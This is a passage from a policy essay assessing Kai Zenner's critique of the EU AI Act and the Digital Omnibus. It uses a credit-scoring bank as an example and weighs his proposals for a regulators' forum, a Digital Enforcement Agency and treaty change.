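Zenner approves of several parts of the Act besides its use of standards. Its definition of AI follows the OECD's, so companies encounter similar concepts abroad. Article 8 ties the high-risk requirements to a system's intended purpose. The Act also divides duties along the supply chain, so a small firm building on another company's model does not have to fulfil all of them itself.

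Most of his complaints concern uncertainty. He considers the definitions in Article 3 vague and the limits of the bans and high-risk uses unclear. Annex III, for example, covers AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. If a bank used one model to flag loan applications that look either unaffordable or fraudulent, its lawyers would have to decide how far the exemption goes.

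Zenner also argues that frequent changes to AI systems force companies into repeated conformity assessments. This is overstated, because Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as one. A bank could therefore retrain its credit model every quarter within documented limits without a new assessment, but it would need one if it started using the model to price life insurance. Zenner's objection is stronger for systems with many possible uses, because a provider cannot plan for all of them in advance.

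Zenner also complains that the AI Act's new authorities overlap with regulators who already supervise AI in finance and health, because the Act applies across the economy. He says companies buy expensive certification that the law does not require, which benefits consultants and law firms. This claim is plausible, but he gives no figures.

### A bank that scores credit

A large bank that builds its own model to decide who gets a loan, for example, is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The five benefits on Zenner's slide for the financial sector would affect such a bank as follows.

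| Benefit | Legal source | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later high-risk deadline | AI regulation | In force | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Relief for smaller companies | AI regulation | In force | None, because the bank is too large |
| Single portal for reporting incidents | Data omnibus | Under negotiation | One filing after a cyberattack instead of several |
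| 96-hour deadline for reporting data breaches | Data omnibus | Under negotiation | One day more than the GDPR now allows |
| GDPR basis for using sensitive data in AI | Data omnibus | Under negotiation | Possible use of data that it cannot train on today |

So far, the bank has gained only time. The change that matters most to its developers, access to sensitive data for AI, is also one of the least certain, since Zenner lists it among the parts of the data omnibus in dispute in the Parliament. Opposition also continues outside the Parliament. Muna Turki reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the proposal is expected to weaken employees' data rights.

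The bank's main duties under the AI Act stay the same. It must complete a conformity assessment and, under Article 10, check that its training data suit the people it will score, such as young applicants with little credit history. Article 14 requires a design that lets a loan officer understand the score's limits and overrule the score. Article 27 requires the bank to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups it could harm and what the bank would do about it. Zenner objects that these duties come on top of the rules on risky models already in banking law.

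He overstates the problem when he says that nobody has reconciled the two layers. Article 17 of the AI Act lets banks meet most of its quality-management duty through the internal governance rules of financial law. But no comparable provision covers all of Article 10 or Article 27, so much of the overlap remains.

Zenner's list of seven supervisors is also too long. It names the European Central Bank, the three EU authorities for banking, securities and insurance, the AI market-surveillance authorities, the data protection authorities and the AI Office. The securities and insurance authorities have little to do with an ordinary loan, and the banking authority mostly writes guidance. Article 74 also makes the national financial supervisor responsible for a bank's lending AI by default, although a member state may choose another body. The bank would usually face three or four supervisors: the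 Central Bank, its national financial supervisor, a data protection authority and, in some countries, a separate AI authority. But if the model treated an ethnic minority unfairly, several of them could still investigate it under different laws, and the Omnibus does not merge their roles.

### Cosmetic change or loss of protection

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. But she believes the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, which points towards lighter duties for the bank. Zenner puts more weight on unclear rules and competing authorities.

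Other critics see a loss of protection. Tech Policy Press' *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* (2026) treats "simplification" as a technocratic label for a rollback. Verfassungsblog's *This Is Not Simplification* (2026) argues that the data omnibus limits rights without making the law clearer. It cites, for example, the new definition of personal data, under which information would no longer be personal for a company that cannot identify the people concerned. If the bank replaced customers' names with codes before giving their records to an analytics firm, the GDPR might not apply to the firm's use of those records.

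These criticisms are compatible because they concern different people and partly different laws. The AI regulation changes little for the bank except when it must comply. If the bank refuses someone a loan in the spring of 2027, the delay means it does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on biased data and human oversight. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions still protect that person, and the high-risk rules will apply to new systems later. The loss of protection is therefore mostly temporary, whereas the data omnibus could reduce protection permanently.

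The two camps also agree on more than their language suggests. Like Zenner, the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) wants better-funded regulators and less fragmentation. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, finds a few provisions in the data omnibus that simplify the law and more that would work against the Commission's aims.

### Regulation and Europe's AI gap

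Zenner told his Hamburg audience that Europe's AI gap with the United States and China was widening, and he partly blamed regulation. He argues that legal uncertainty holds back investment and that most European companies settle for being deployers, buying finished products from large US firms. The AI Act does give companies a reason to buy AI systems rather than build them. If the bank bought its credit model, the seller would have to do the conformity assessment, and the bank would have fewer duties.

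The timing weakens this argument. The high-risk rules had not applied to anyone when Zenner spoke in July 2026. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. He dates Europe's decline from 2010, eleven years before the Commission proposed the Act. Companies do react to laws in advance, and an investor in 2024 could have avoided a credit-scoring start-up because of costs expected in 2026, but Zenner offers no measure of that effect.

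His figures on the GDPR are better evidence because that law has applied since 2018. They show that it led European firms to store 26% less data and process 15% less than US firms. But they measure the use of data, not success in AI, and some reduction was intended, since the law requires companies to collect no more data than they need.

In his slides, Zenner also attributes the gap to the United States having more venture capital, talent and infrastructure, and one large digital market. The experts interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *What's Behind Europe's Push to Simplify Tech Regulation* accept that EU rules can burden small firms, but most doubt that deregulation alone would do much for Europe. Regulation has probably discouraged some European AI development, but Zenner has not shown that it is a main cause of the gap.

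### Counting the laws and the regulators

Zenner supports his case with counts that have risen sharply. In 2025 he cited 133 digital initiatives and 82 governance mechanisms, and in 2026 he and Koomen cited 171 laws and 315 bodies.

The first pair of totals measures different things, because the 133 initiatives include proposals and plans, while the 171 are laws that already apply. The nearest 2025 equivalent to the 171 is the 101 laws then in force. Another nine were in negotiation and fifteen were planned, so the total would have reached only 125 if all of them had passed. (That is eight short of 133, and the slides do not explain the gap.) New legislation cannot account for most of the rise to 171, so the later count must include more kinds of law.

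The same is probably true of the bodies. *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025) covered only EU-level bodies and left out expert groups that merely advise the Commission on detailed rules. The new count of 315 comes from research for a later publication and includes any body with a role in governance, enforcement or implementation. According to the paper, these bodies are also at EU level, so national regulators cannot explain the increase. Koomen was less precise when she told Bertuzzi that enforcement was split across more than 300 "EU and national bodies".

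According to the paper, the 315 bodies hold 597 mandates between them, and the Commission has about a third of these. Only 18 of the Commission's mandates are for enforcement, and they cover 12 of the 171 laws. This supports the claim that the EU has put more effort into writing and coordinating rules than into enforcing them centrally, although national authorities are meant to enforce many of the other laws.

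### From the "European Way" to a forum of regulators

Zenner identifies weak articles in the AI Act but does not offer new wording for them in his slides, the interview with Jahangir or the paper with Koomen. The only amendment proposed in the paper would move enforcement powers to another body. His documented remedies are therefore mainly institutional. This fits his 2025 view that nobody should reopen the Act's political decisions, but it is harder to reconcile with his complaint in Hamburg that the Omnibus left the Act's substance untouched. He may want lawmakers to merge the duties in AI and banking law without lowering them, but does not explain how.

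Zenner's main institutional idea is a digital enforcement agency more independent than the Commission. It goes back to May 2025, when *The European Way* (Zenner and Muñoz, 2025), written with several co-authors, argued that Europe was too dependent on foreign technology and proposed six packages of reforms. Zenner told Jahangir a month later that the paper included such an agency. If there was no political appetite for one, he said, Europe should at least have a platform where its regulators could coordinate. Muñoz and Zenner (2025) presented the wider strategy again in *The “European Way”* on 19 November, the day the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

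As the first step of the 2026 plan, Zenner and Koomen propose an EU Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, modelled on one in the United Kingdom. In 2025 this was the fallback option. The forum would bring together the EU bodies for AI, data protection, platforms, cybersecurity, telecoms, competition and finance. The Commission would chair it without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, would run its secretariat. They think it could start in 2027.

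The forum could not issue binding decisions, but it could still help the bank, for example with joint guidance on how one set of data checks might satisfy the AI Act, the GDPR and banking rules. This part of the plan addresses Zenner's finance example most directly.

### The Digital Enforcement Agency

The second step is an agency to take over the Commission's enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI models, online platforms and "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to large digital markets. Zenner and Koomen object that the Commission enforces these rules while negotiating on trade and security. They point to its delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025, after the US government threatened tariffs.

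The agency could open investigations, demand information, inspect companies, interview people and carry out audits. Its board, rather than the Commission, would impose fines and remedies. Companies could appeal to an internal board and then to the EU courts. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules. National authorities would keep domestic cases, and the agency could take over cross-border GDPR cases only after the Commission found that national enforcement had failed.

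This would reduce but not remove political pressure on individual cases. A foreign government could still press the Commission over which companies to designate, or ask the EU to change the law.

Zenner and Koomen want a staff of 450 to 500. They allow ten people for each company in each of four fields:

- **Gatekeepers:** 70
- **Online safety:** 180
- **AI models and data:** 140
- **Democratic integrity:** 80

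This makes 470 people for only 20 to 24 companies, because most companies fall into more than one field. About 350 would move from the Commission, and the agency would recruit another 100 to 150. But the 350 are planned posts rather than current staff. The paper reports a 76% staffing shortfall in the supervision of gatekeepers, so the agency could open with far fewer inspectors than intended.

To avoid creating a new body, the authors would convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes and already has offices, accounts and staff. They would make the change alongside the EU's 2028–2034 budget, and Koomen warned in Bertuzzi's report that the next chance would come only seven years later. In their summary they promise "no standalone legislative proposal", but their detailed plan contradicts this. An executive agency cannot enforce the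 law against companies, so the EU would have to pass a founding act and amend each of the relevant digital laws. Using HaDEA would therefore save some administrative work but little legislative work.

The EU courts also limit what an agency may do. Under the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, the EU may give agencies clearly defined executive powers but not broad discretion to make policy. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that the EU's securities regulator could use some discretion within precise limits. Zenner and Koomen rely on that judgment and on the new EU anti-money-laundering authority, but admit that some constitutional tension would remain.

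Zenner's two criticisms are connected because an agency needs precisely defined powers to survive a court challenge, and he considers much of the AI Act vague. Transferring enforcement to an agency would not make the Act's wording clearer. Bruegel similarly argues, in a March 2026 policy brief on delegating these powers, that the Act's notion of systemic risk is still ill-defined and that enforcers could use that vagueness for political ends.

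The agency would also do little for the bank, because it would supervise large platforms and model providers, while national authorities would continue to check credit scoring.

### Treaty change and the policy cycle

The third step is to change the EU treaties to allow fully independent enforcement agencies across the digital economy. Alongside the agency for AI, data and platforms, the EU would have stronger bodies for cybersecurity and telecoms and an independent competition authority. Digital rules in finance and the media would eventually get their own agencies, which would finally cover the bank. Zenner and Koomen call the treaty change's feasibility an open question, but it looks unlikely because every member state would have to agree to it and ratify it.

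Zenner's broadest remedy is to restore Better Regulation, so that lawmakers evaluate and correct one law before they write the next. He believes the EU has replaced this cycle with a "permanent crisis mode", in which it rushes laws through and does not learn from earlier ones. In 2025, he, Marcus and Sekut had already said the Commission "totally disregarded" Better Regulation in its first omnibus, on sustainability rules.

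*Achieving "Simplicity by design" in EU Better Regulation in times of disinformation*, by BAUM e.V. and two other German groups, supports this. It reports that the OECD rates evaluating laws after adoption as the weakest part of EU lawmaking, and cites the European Ombudsman's criticism that the Commission poorly justified the urgency of its omnibus procedures. Meanwhile, new laws keep coming. Scott (2026) reports in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised the savings from twelve omnibus proposals and announced a new EU Kids Act in the same speech.

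The timing of the Commission's Digital Fitness Check also supports Zenner. The check, which examines how the EU's digital laws work together, should produce findings in early 2027, after the Omnibus has changed one of the most important of those laws. Zenner gives few details of how to repair the cycle. The most concrete proposal is for the new agency to publish yearly enforcement priorities and reports on emerging risks, so that lawmakers can learn from what inspectors find. He and Koomen would nevertheless create their forum through another omnibus, possibly alongside the Fitness Check, and they do not say what impact assessment should precede it.
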